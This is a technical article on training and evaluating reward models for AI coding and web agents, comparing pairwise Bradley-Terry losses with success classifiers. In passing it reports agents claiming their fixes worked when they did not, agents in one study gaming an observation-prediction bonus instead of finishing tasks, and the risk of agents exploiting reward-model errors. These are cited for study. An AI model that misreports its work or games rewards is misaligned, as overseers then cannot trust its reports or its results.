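A model that assigns an explicit probability to ties is more flexible. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that plain Bradley-Terry training often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps, while the version with ties keeps those gaps near zero. But modeling ties doesn't remove the basic objection that matching outcomes aren't evidence of equal quality.

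### Recovering signal with judged comparisons

A judge can rank attempts that receive the same result from the outcome check. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* does this with Behavioral Self-Rewarding, in which a software agent judges its own attempts during reinforcement learning.

The agent makes eight attempts at each issue, which are grouped by whether they pass the tests. The same language model then compares attempts within each group. Its input is the issue, the shared outcome, a correct reference patch and a shortened record of each attempt that omits the agent's private reasoning. It compares failed attempts on progress towards the real bug, useful evidence and sensible edits, and passing attempts on whether the fix is efficient and well targeted. It then picks the better attempt and rates the preference as slight, clear or strong.

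For eight attempts, the Swiss schedule uses five rounds of four comparisons, for a total of 20 instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. Where possible, each round matches attempts that have similar numbers of wins and haven't met. The saving depends on group size. Groups of up to four get every comparison anyway, and a group of six still needs all 15.

A Bradley-Terry fit turns the results into one score per attempt, with stronger preferences counting two or three times as much. The method ignores attempts that score near the group average and converts the other scores into small bonuses and penalties. Before these adjustments, a failure earns 0 and a success earns 1. The main experiments adjust only failures, by up to 0.15, so no failed attempt can earn more than a successful one.

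The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved, first with training on test results alone and then with the judged comparisons added. The last benchmark consists of command-line tasks.

| Agent | Training steps | SWE-Bench Verified | SWE-bench-Live | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 270 | 31.0 / 33.2 | 7.1 / 8.7 | 7.1 / 7.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 400 | 32.1 / 34.7 | 6.3 / 8.1 | 6.7 / 8.2 |
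| Qwen3-32B | 270 | 34.4 / 35.5 | 7.7 / 8.6 | 4.9 / 5.6 |

All nine differences are positive, but they come from at most three training runs per method, and the reported error bars cover only variation across repeated tests. The control experiment is more convincing. Judged bonuses gave 33.2%, compared with 31.0% for tests alone and 30.9% for random bonuses of the same size. Judging successes as well as failures gave 33.1%, so the extra comparisons did not help. The method added about 20% to training time.

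The paper trains no separate reward model, so its results don't show how well these comparisons would work as training pairs. But the comparisons are an obvious source of pairs for tasks where every trajectory fails. The judge can use the reference patch to label each pair, and the reward model then has to predict the same label without the patch.

Judged pairs should probably get less weight than pairs from tests. When a stronger model, Kimi K2.5, repeated 200 comparisons at intervals during training, its verdicts agreed with the agent's at a macro F1 score of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. A classifier can't directly use these comparisons, because two failed attempts both have the label 0.

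### How each loss moves the scores

With the data ready, training adjusts the scores along the slope of the loss. The sigmoid has derivative $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, so differentiating $-\log\sigma(s)$ for a success gives $\sigma(s)-1$, and differentiating $-\log(1-\sigma(s))$ for a failure gives $\sigma(s)$. Both cases fit one formula:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{class}}}{\partial s}=\sigma(s)-y$$

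For a pair with score gap $d=s^+-s^-$, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{pair}}}{\partial s^+}=-(1-\sigma(d)),\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{pair}}}{\partial s^-}=1-\sigma(d)$$

Training moves each score against its slope. The table gives the strength of the push, upwards for the success and downwards for the failure.

| Situation | Scores (success, failure) | Classifier, success | Classifier, failure | Pairwise, both |
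|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error | −3, 3 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| Near tie around zero | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.450 |
| Near tie at a high level | 5.1, 4.9 | 0.006 | 0.993 | 0.450 |
| Separated around zero | 5, −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| Separated, both high | 8, 3 | 0.0003 | 0.953 | 0.007 |

The two losses behave similarly when scores are centred on zero. They differ when both attempts score high, as can happen on an easy task. In the last row, the successful attempt already scores well above the failed one, so pairwise training barely changes the scores. Classification training still lowers the failed attempt's score sharply, because the model gives that attempt a 95% chance of success.

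These slopes apply to scores, but training changes the network's weights. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, work out the next step for Bradley-Terry training. With $z^+$ and $z^-$ for the network's final vectors, the gradient for the last layer's weights has length

$$(1-\sigma(d))\;\lVert z^+-z^-\rVert$$

The first factor is the error, and the second is the distance between the two vectors. Two nearly identical attempts therefore produce a weak update even when the reward model ranks them in the wrong order. Long agent trajectories can be this similar, sharing nearly all of their steps and differing in one decisive edit.

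Switching to a classifier wouldn't solve this. If a success and a failure both score 0, their combined classification gradient for the last layer is $-\frac12(z^+-z^-)$, which also approaches zero as $z^+$ and $z^-$ approach each other.

Xie and colleagues propose dividing each pair's loss by the distance and multiplying it by a running average of distances. They tested this on chat and reasoning data with two small language models and two training sets. It raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points in all four settings. Accuracy on reasoning pairs, which often differ by a single mistake, rose by 3 to 8 points. Without the running average, the method did worse than ordinary training.

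The correction is riskier with noisy labels. Suppose two attempts make the same code change, but an unreliable test passes one and fails the other. Their vectors may be very close, so the correction would give this meaningless pair extra weight.

### Reading each trajectory once

The program can score each trajectory once and compute the loss for every pair from those scores. Task B's 25 pairs are formed from only ten distinct trajectories, so scoring each once takes 190,000 tokens at Pan and colleagues' average of 19,000 per trajectory. Processing each pair separately would mean reading 50 trajectories, or 950,000 tokens.

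Each attempt then receives the sum of the pushes from all its pairs. Take two successes with scores 2 and 0, and two failures with scores 1 and −1. The success at 2 gets upward pushes of 0.269 and 0.047, a total of 0.316. The success at 0 gets 0.731 and 0.269, a total of 1.000. The failure at 1 gets a total downward push of 1.000, and the failure at −1 gets 0.316. The most misplaced attempts, the success at 0 and the failure at 1, get the largest pushes, and the upward and downward pushes add up to zero.

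This approach goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. Human labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Shuffling the resulting pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data, because each response appeared in several separate updates. Putting all pairs from a prompt into one batch and averaging their losses fixed this and reduced computation.

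Ten long trajectories may not fit in memory together. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, moves any responses that don't fit into later batches, but this loses the pairs split across batches. To keep every pair, the program can first score the trajectories one at a time without storing intermediate results, then compute the derivative of the total loss with respect to each score. It then runs the model on each trajectory again, multiplies the gradient of its score by that derivative, and adds up the results before updating the weights. This gives the same gradient as processing all the trajectories together, with one extra forward pass per trajectory, as long as random elements such as dropout are off.

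Long training rarely helps. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model with batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.000002, and found that one pass through the data worked best. With eight attempts per issue, Pan and colleagues solved 29.8% of issues using a classifier trained with LoRA and 27.2% using one with all its weights trained. They suggest that LoRA limits overfitting.

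### Combining the losses

A developer can also train on both targets at once:

$$L = L_{\text{pair}} + \lambda L_{\text{class}}$$

The pairwise part mainly trains the order of trajectories within a task. The classification part sets the level of the scores and lets tasks with uniform outcomes contribute. For the pair with scores 8 and 3, $\lambda=0.5$ gives the failure a downward push of about 0.48, mostly from the classification part. With unlimited data, the two parts don't conflict, because correct success probabilities also imply the correct score gaps. With limited data, a large $\lambda$ again pushes the model to predict task difficulty.

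*Cross-Environment Neural Reranking for Sample-Efficient Action Selection in Text-Based Agents* (Shao, 2026) uses this loss with $\lambda=0.5$ to train a model with only 184 million parameters, which scores single actions instead of whole trajectories. At each point in an expert's recording, the model has to pick the expert's action from an average of nearly nine candidates. Across household tasks, WebShop and ScienceWorld, its accuracy was 55 percentage points higher than that of random ordering, averaged over four training runs.

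Shao reports that training was stable with this weight, which shows that the combined loss works, but doesn't compare it with either loss alone, so the result doesn't show whether combining them is better. Many of the wrong candidates are also easy to reject because they come from other situations.

Another design gives each loss its own output layer on a shared network. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains one layer on pairs and another on numerical ratings, and proves that accurate individual scores also limit errors in ordering pairs. For agents, the second layer could predict success instead, so the developer could rank attempts with the first layer and read success probabilities from the second.

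### How training goes wrong

Length is the easiest shortcut to overlook. In Pan and colleagues' data, about 90% of successful trajectories had between 19 and 87 messages, while at least a quarter of failures had nine or fewer and at least a tenth had 100 or more. A model could therefore reject over a third of the failures by counting messages. Message count is legitimate evidence, since an agent that gives up early or runs out of turns has probably failed, but it doesn't help to choose among attempts of ordinary length. A developer can find out how much a reward model relies on length by comparing its within-task accuracy with that of a simple model given only the message count.

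Confident wording is another shortcut a reward model can learn. *R2E-Gym* (2025) trained a YES/NO classifier like Pan and colleagues' on software trajectories. In one failed attempt that the classifier wrongly accepted, it gave the most attention to the agent's claims that its fix worked. Such claims are unreliable even when the agent has run tests. In *EGSS* (2026), the agent ran its own tests in 440 of 500 software attempts, and 35.7% of those attempts still failed.

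*R2E-Gym* also tested the classifier with parts of its input removed. Choosing among 26 attempts per issue, the classifier picked a correct one for 42.8% of issues with the full record, 41.4% without the agent's thoughts and 37.6% with only the final code change. The small drop from removing thoughts suggests that actions and observations, such as test output, matter more, although the paper concludes that the classifier relies heavily on thoughts. A developer who worries that confident wording in the thoughts will sway the classifier can therefore delete them with little loss of accuracy.

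If failures are too easy to recognise, the loss soon approaches zero and accuracy on held-out synthetic pairs is nearly perfect, but accuracy on natural attempts is much lower. ARMAP's synthetic failures may have had this problem. Zhao warns that obviously bad examples teach only coarse preferences. This follows from the slopes above, since a pair contributes almost nothing more once it is well separated.

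Finding harder examples takes a lot of filtering. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) started with 66,000 software trajectories and searched them for pairs that dealt with related issues in the same function. It hid the contents of the code changes and used another model to reject pairs with superficial clues. About 1,000 pairs remained. Each pair spans two issues, so the pairs don't suit Bradley-Terry training directly, but the same filters would work for matched pairs.

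Scores are drifting if their mean or spread keeps changing while within-task accuracy on held-out tasks stays flat. The pairwise loss allows both kinds of drift. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores after training so that human-written answers averaged zero. *Cheems* adds a penalty during training for scores far from zero, which keeps them from growing too large but may not improve the ranking. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, a similar penalty left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.23% compared with 72.25%.

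Wrong outcome labels are harder to detect because the error is in the outcome check itself. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025) separated code changes that passed the tests from those that were valid. In one group of bugs, the agent found a passing change for 68% but a valid one for only 24%. The figures were 78% and 62% in a second group, and 25.6% and 17.9% in a third. Tests written by a language model can be worse. *R2E-Gym* found that for a small share of issues, up to 10% of generated tests passed wrong changes and failed right ones.

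A wrong label typically shows up as an example whose loss stays high late in training. Such examples also have a disproportionate influence. A correctly labelled pair with a gap of 5 has a push of 0.007, while a mislabelled pair with a gap of −5 has a push of 0.993, as much as 148 correct pairs combined. The ratio is the same for a classifier with scores of 5 and −5. Developers should therefore check the highest-loss examples by hand, starting with attempts that made identical changes but have opposite labels.

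If there are too many pairs to check, the loss can allow for labelling errors. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of judgments are random, which replaces $\sigma(d)$ with $0.9\,\sigma(d)+0.05$ and cuts the size of the gradient from the mislabelled pair from 0.993 to 0.107. Label smoothing, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values, hardly reduces that gradient, and it lowered average accuracy in both of Xie and colleagues' tests.

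## Testing the scores and matching the target to its use

The result of comparing a classifier with a pairwise model depends on the measure, because only some measures give credit for predicting how hard a task is.

### Four measures that can disagree

Within-task accuracy is the share of matched pairs in which the success scores higher than the failure, with ties counting half. Computing it for each task and then averaging is best, because otherwise tasks with an even split of outcomes dominate. Pooled AUC is the same share computed over all pairs of a success and a failure in the test set, including pairs from different tasks. Best-of-N success is the share of tasks solved by the highest-scoring of N attempts.

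Calibration error compares predicted probabilities with outcomes. The usual version, expected calibration error, sorts attempts into bins by predicted probability and averages the gap in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{success rate}_m - \text{mean prediction}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of attempts in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total.

Suppose an agent succeeds on nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten attempts at a hard task. A reward model scores attempts by task alone, giving 0.9 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.1 to every attempt at the hard one. There are 100 ways to pair a success with a failure. In 81 of them, the success is from the easy task and the failure is from the hard one, so the model ranks them correctly. Another 18 pairs come from a single task and are ties, which count as half. The model misranks the last pair, which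 consists of the hard task's success and the easy task's failure. The pooled AUC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, but the within-task accuracy is only 0.50.

A second model ranks the attempts at each task perfectly but adds an arbitrary offset to each task's scores. It gives the easy task's successes a score of 1 and its failure 0, and the hard task's success 6 and its failures 5.

| Measure | Model that knows only the task | Model that knows only the order | Use it predicts |
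|---|---|---|---|
| Within-task accuracy | 0.50 | 1.00 | Best-of-N selection, reinforcement learning that compares attempts at one task |
| Best-of-10 success | 50% | 100% | Best-of-N selection |
| Pooled AUC | 0.90 | 0.19 | Ranking attempts at different tasks, using one threshold for all tasks |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.59 | Stopping or abstaining at a stated probability |

On larger test sets, pooled AUC depends even less on how the model ranks attempts at the same task. With 500 tasks and the same number of attempts at each, at most one in 500 success–failure pairs comes from a single task. A pairwise model can therefore have a poor pooled AUC and still choose well among attempts at the same task.

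A low calibration error can also be misleading, because a model that predicts the overall success rate for every attempt has an error of zero. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent to state its confidence at each step. Training lowered its mean confidence from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, closer to its success rate of 0.057, and the paper attributes much of the improvement in calibration to the agent learning this base rate. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) also reports the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, which penalises uninformative predictions. In the two-task example, predicting 0.5 for every attempt gives a Brier score of 0.25. Predicting each task's success rate lowers the score to 0.09, but still doesn't help choose between attempts at the same task.

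### Mistakes at the top of the ranking

Within-task accuracy counts all misordered pairs equally, but best-of-N selection depends mostly on the top of the ranking. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task and half succeed. One model ranks a failure first, then the five successes, then the other four failures. Another ranks four successes first, then the five failures, then the last success. Both order 20 of the 25 success-failure pairs correctly, an accuracy of 0.80, but best-of-ten selection returns a failure with the first model and a success with the second.

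Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give an exact formula for computing best-of-N success from a fixed pool. Sort the $K$ attempts at a task from lowest to highest score, and let $y_{(j)}$ be 1 if the attempt at position $j$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the program draws $N$ of the $K$ attempts at random and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance of success is

$$\sum_{j=N}^{K} \frac{\binom{j-1}{N-1}}{\binom{K}{N}}\; y_{(j)}$$

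The fraction is the chance that position $j$ is the highest drawn. For the model that ranks a failure first, the success rate rises from 50% with one attempt to 67% with two, then falls to 50% with five and 0% with ten. More attempts eventually hurt because a larger draw is more likely to include the overrated failure.

The formula uses only the order of the scores, so best-of-N selection needs only the correct order within each task.

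Gui and colleagues tested 13 trained reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving Python programming, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was worse than the average response. With one of these reward models, InternLM2-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave an accuracy 17 points lower than choosing one at random. Accuracy on pairs predicted where choosing from fewer responses (a smaller N) would help about as well as a measure of the top eighth did (AUCs of 0.972 and 0.983). Pairwise accuracy is therefore a good first check, but plotting success against N requires nothing extra once the attempts have scores. The curve is not reliable for values of N larger than the pool of attempts.

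Pooled AUC is a much weaker guide to selection. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on records of programmers working with agents, measuring success by the share of the agent's code that survived in the final version. Three of these models had the same AUC, 0.62, on SWE-bench trajectories. When selecting among eight attempts at each of 148 tasks with both successes and failures, the three models solved 45.6%, 63.6% and 73.8%, compared with 57.9% for random selection.

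### SWE-RM and the verifier that broke training

A verifier that works well for best-of-N selection can still be a poor reward for reinforcement learning. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained two YES/NO classifiers for software trajectories and used each to choose among attempts. Verifier A improved the success rate by 4.7 points and verifier B by 4.5. When they used the verifiers as rewards, the agent trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

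A's pooled AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large. Shum and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs good selection, discrimination and calibration. However, while both verifiers were trained on 20,000 trajectories, the data differed. A's came from several agents and datasets, with two successes per failure. B's came from a single dataset and from an agent other than the one being scored, with four failures per success. The experiment shows that verifiers with similar selection gains can differ in important ways, but it doesn't identify which difference caused the collapse.

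The pooled measures may not be the right explanation, because the training algorithm subtracts the average reward of the attempts at each task, which would cancel any task offset in the raw score. Shum and colleagues computed AUC over 16,000 trajectories from 500 tasks, so nearly all of it reflects comparisons between tasks, which the algorithm doesn't make. Their plots of scores for eight individual tasks are more relevant, and show that verifier B often gave low scores to successes and high scores to failures at the same task. Such errors don't affect best-of-N selection unless they change which attempt ranks first, but reinforcement learning uses every attempt. Shum and colleagues don't report within-task accuracy, which would measure these errors directly.

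A calibrated reward does not always give unbiased training updates, although *SWE-RM* argues in an appendix that it does. A model that scores every attempt at a task with the task's true success rate is perfectly calibrated, but all the attempts then have the same reward, so the average update is zero and the agent learns nothing.

Shum and colleagues also varied the ratio of successes to failures in the training data while keeping its size fixed. They tested the resulting classifiers on trajectories from two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. Each cell lists the result for Flash first, then for Max.

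| Successes : failures | Pooled AUC | Calibration error | Best-of-32 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 / 0.755 | 0.080 / 0.121 | 62.0% / 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 / 0.734 | 0.132 / 0.157 | 60.8% / 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 / 0.736 | 0.235 / 0.371 | 61.0% / 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 / 0.742 | 0.185 / 0.299 | 61.6% / 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 / 0.738 | 0.349 / 0.541 | 60.2% / 70.6% |

The ratio of successes to failures in the training data has a large effect on calibration and little effect on selection. The best-of-32 results differ by at most 2.4 points, and each has a standard error of about 2 points. At 1:8, 11% of the training examples are successes, but Max succeeds 67% of the time. This 56-point difference is close to the measured calibration error of 0.541, so much of that error is probably a uniform shift in the log-odds, which a developer could correct after training.

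The final model, also called SWE-RM, is a YES/NO classifier trained on about 100,000 trajectories. It has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Shum and colleagues removed tasks with no successful attempts because these often had faulty tests or vague descriptions. Pairwise training couldn't have used those tasks either.

Using SWE-RM to choose among 32 attempts raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0% for Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Max. Choosing with the older classifier by Pan and colleagues gave 51.2% and 65.4%, slightly below the rates for a single attempt. Yet that classifier's pooled AUC on Flash's trajectories was 0.776, almost the same as SWE-RM's 0.783. Input length may explain much of the gap in success rates. Pan and colleagues' model reads up to 32,000 tokens, and Shum and colleagues found that only 12.5% of trajectories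 fit within that limit. When they increased their own model's limit from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, best-of-32 success rose from 67.4% to 74.4%.

SWE-RM is strong evidence that a classifier can work well for software agents. But neither its main experiments nor its appendices include a pairwise baseline, so a pairwise model trained on the same trajectories might do better or worse.

### Stopping, abstaining and comparing tasks

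An agent can save money by making one attempt at a time and stopping when the result is good enough. It can also hand the task to a person when no attempt is good enough. Both decisions need an absolute score, not just a ranking of the attempts. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that a pairwise model always ranks some candidate highest, even when all of them are unacceptable. In their experiments, unacceptable selections more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32.

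Their remedy is to let the people labelling responses reject all of them. Rejection becomes another option with a fixed score of zero, and the probability of choosing response $i$ from $J$ responses is

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{s_j}}$$

A score above zero now means the response is more likely to be chosen than rejected. In writing positive film reviews, a version tuned for reliability made 70% fewer unacceptable selections than ordinary best-of-N selection. A version tuned for speed stopped at the first acceptable response and was 22% faster on average.

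With only one response, the formula becomes $e^s/(e^s+1)$, which is $\sigma(s)$, the success classifier. A classifier is therefore a Bradley-Terry model that compares every attempt with a fixed reference whose score is zero, counting a success as a win and a failure as a loss. The fixed reference gives the classifier's scores an absolute level, which ordinary pairs don't provide.

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) instead sets a separate standard for each prompt, such as the 90th percentile of the scores the language model's responses usually get. This makes scores from different prompts comparable for deciding when further sampling is worthwhile. It works with a pairwise model because adding a constant to all of a task's scores moves the percentile by the same amount. But if the agent fails every attempt at a task, the top tenth of its attempts are also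 failures, so the rule can't be used to decide when the agent should abstain.

Wang and colleagues tested early stopping with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and a limit of eight attempts. The model that was best at selection stopped after 1.35 attempts on average, and its success rate was 17.7 points above random selection. This result is hard to interpret, because a model that did 12.3 points worse than random at best-of-8 selection still gained 12.9 points from early stopping. A developer should compare any stopping rule with a random one that makes the same average number of attempts.

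A useful test for abstaining is the success rate among the attempts with the highest predicted probabilities. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence had a success rate of 49.3% before training and 56% to 66% after it, depending on the method. Learning the base rate alone can't produce this gain, but knowing which tasks are easy can, and that is useful for deciding which tasks to hand to a person.

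Selecting training data across tasks also requires comparable scores, but a scorer that predicts task difficulty can favor records from easy tasks. Wang and colleagues ranked agent records by predicted success and fine-tuned another agent on the best ones. It solved 239 of 500 issues, compared with 231 after training on random records and 233 without fine-tuning. These differences are small and could be noise. Favoring easy tasks would also leave out many of the records an agent could learn most from, so it may be better to choose the best attempts within each task.

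### Reinforcement learning with normalised groups

Many reinforcement learning algorithms for agents, including GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), sample a group of attempts at each task and convert each reward $R_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the mean cancels the task offset, so the arbitrary level of a pairwise model's scores on each task doesn't affect the advantages. This works only with raw scores. If a program applies the sigmoid first, scores of 2 and 0 become 0.88 and 0.50, a gap of 0.38, but scores of 7 and 5 become 0.999 and 0.993, a gap of 0.006. This shrinkage matters when the program adds the sigmoid output to another reward, such as a test result.

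Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn negligible score differences into full-sized updates. Suppose all four attempts at a task fail. Rewards based only on test results are equal, so there is nothing to learn from the group. If the developer adds a reward model's scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the advantages become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Success labels provide no direct evidence about the order of failures, so this update may follow an accidental feature of either kind of model.

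In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave agents a small bonus for predicting the next observation. In the ALFWorld household tasks, the bonus could add at most 0.1 to an attempt's total reward, compared with 10 for success. All eleven training runs that kept both the bonus and the division by the standard deviation collapsed. The ALFWorld agents predicted observations almost perfectly but hardly ever completed a task. Cutting the bonus to a tenth of its size didn't help, because the division cancels the change in scale. Removing only the division brought performance back to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

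Wang's algorithm pooled the rewards of individual steps, up to about 200 per group, so one reward could produce an advantage of about 14. With four whole trajectories, the limit is 1.5, so the danger is smaller for trajectory scores. Shum and colleagues also trained successfully with this normalisation. They added SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, to a base reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a finished failure and −0.5 for an unfinished attempt. The agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified issues, compared with 51.8% when it trained on test results alone. Score differences between failures can therefore help if they are informative.

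If they don't, the simplest fix is to subtract the mean without dividing. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this improved the quality and variety of chat responses when a Bradley-Terry-style model supplied the rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Under its assumptions, the minimum squared error of a task's normalised update is inversely proportional to the variance of that task's rewards. Skipping all-failure groups is less effective, and in Wang's experiments it left the agent 9.9 points below the baseline.

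Without the division, the size of the scores matters again. A pairwise model's score gaps grow as training continues, so a developer should divide all scores by one fixed number, such as the typical spread of scores within a held-out task.

### Calibrating the scores after training

A developer can turn scores into probabilities with labelled attempts at tasks held out from training. The standard method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, $a$ and $c$, by minimising the cross-entropy of

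$$p = \sigma(a s + c)$$

For a classifier, $c$ corrects a uniform shift in the scores, such as one caused by the ratio of successes to failures in the training data. $a$ corrects scores that are too extreme. Neither changes the order of the attempts as long as $a$ is positive.

This isn't enough for a pairwise model, as an earlier example shows. In that example, a hard task has an offset of −3, an easy one has an offset of 2, and each has attempts with $r = 1$ and $r = 0$. Suppose a pairwise model has learned these values of $r$ perfectly and uses them as its scores on both tasks.

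| Score | True success chance, hard task | True success chance, easy task | Best single correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.46 |

Any correction that uses only the score, however flexible, must give the same probability to equal scores on both tasks. If attempts with the same score succeed at a rate of 0.95 on the easy task and 0.12 on the hard one, and each task has the same number of attempts, the best correction predicts the average, 0.54. Every prediction is then wrong by about 0.42. Pooled calibration error doesn't reveal this, because the average success rate across both tasks matches the prediction. Measuring calibration separately for easy and hard tasks reveals the error.

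To restore the offset, the correction needs information about the task:

$$p = \sigma\bigl(a\,(s - \bar s_x) + d(x)\bigr)$$

Here $\bar s_x$ is the average score of several attempts at task $x$. Subtracting it removes the arbitrary level of that task's scores. $d(x)$ estimates the agent's log-odds of success on such tasks, and could come from a second model that reads the instruction or from the agent's record on similar tasks. With a single attempt, $s$ equals $\bar s_x$, so the pairwise model contributes nothing and the prediction depends only on $d(x)$. A developer who must judge single attempts is better off with a classifier or a combined loss.

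*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) calibrates step scores by comparing them with the success rates of many continuations from the same point. For agents, this again requires restoring the environment to that point.

### How current models do on pairs of trajectories

*Aligning Agents via Planning* presents Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark that measures something close to within-task accuracy. Each of its 1,171 pairs contains two trajectories by agents given the same task and software tools. The labels come from graded judgments of planning, error recovery, safety and the use of irrelevant tools, so the better trajectory isn't always a success, nor is the worse one always a failure.

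Random guessing gives 50%. The best system, Qwen-Plus, is a language model that reads both trajectories together, and it averaged 69.96% over seven categories. The best model that scores trajectories separately, the 70-billion-parameter Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averaged 69.21%. These two results are effectively equal, because each average has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The error is that large because some categories are small, with only 51 pairs on refusing unsafe requests.

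Accuracy dropped sharply on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens, where several models did worse than chance. It fell most steeply for language models that read both trajectories together, probably because their input contains two full trajectories, and more gradually for models that score each trajectory separately. Above 30 turns, however, joint reading averaged 65.8%, while separate scoring averaged 52.0%, little better than chance. Common mistakes included rewarding unnecessary tool calls, accepting a repeat of the same failed call as recovery, and preferring an agent that completed the original plan after the user had changed the request. It would be useful to test a new reward model for each of these mistakes separately.

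The benchmark also has a small test of best-of-4 selection on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures how well models call software functions. The last column divides each selector's gain over random selection by the gain from perfect selection.

| Selector | Accuracy on Plan-RewardBench | Score after selection | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 49.32 | 0% |
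| Llama-3.2-8B | 50.67% | 49.41 | 1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 66.46% | 52.13 | 23% |
| RRM-32B | 66.45% | 52.35 | 25% |
| Qwen-Max | 68.92% | 54.19 | 40% |
| Qwen-Plus | 69.96% | 55.14 | 48% |
| Perfect | 100% | 61.47 | 100% |

Pairwise accuracy predicts the order of the selectors almost exactly, but five selectors are too few to show a general rule. Even the best selector achieves less than half of the possible gain. The benchmark doesn't show whether pairwise training or success/failure classification works better, because the models differ in size, training data and many other ways.

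### A fair comparison of the two targets

A developer with an outcome check could run the missing comparison on software or web tasks as follows.

1. **Split the data by task.** Use separate tasks for training, tuning and testing. For software, keep whole projects separate, so that a classifier can't do well by memorising which projects are easy.

2. **Use the same natural attempts and labels.** Train the pairwise model and one classifier only on tasks with both successes and failures, which isolates the effect of the loss. Then train a second classifier on all tasks. Its lead over the first shows how much the tasks that produce no pairs are worth.

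3. **Start from the same model.** Both targets should have the same base model, scoring layer, input limit and amount of training computation. Neither model should have to cut off long trajectories that the other can read in full.

4. **Tune both equally.** Try the same number of learning rates and stopping points for each, and choose by within-task accuracy on the tuning tasks. Cross-entropy is unsuitable for this choice because it penalises the pairwise model's arbitrary levels.

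5. **Repeat the training.** If results vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, three runs per target leave a standard error of 1.2 points on the difference, and ten leave 0.7.

6. **Score one fixed pool of attempts.** Include attempts by an agent that supplied no training data. Report within-task accuracy and best-of-N success for every N up to the size of the pool, along with random and perfect selection. Pan and colleagues' classifier, for example, achieved about half of the possible gain with 16 attempts.

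7. **Compare the models task by task.** If their choices have different outcomes on 10% of 500 test tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. Attempts at one task aren't independent, so any resampling should draw whole tasks.

8. **Test absolute levels separately.** Calibrate both models on the same labelled tasks, give both the same information about difficulty, and report the Brier score and the success rate of accepted attempts. A pairwise model shouldn't lose a best-of-N comparison because of poor calibration.

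9. **Train an agent with each model.** This is necessary only if the developer plans to use the scores for reinforcement learning. Use the same normalisation for both, and measure success with the outcome check, since the agent may learn to exploit errors that never appeared in the fixed pool.
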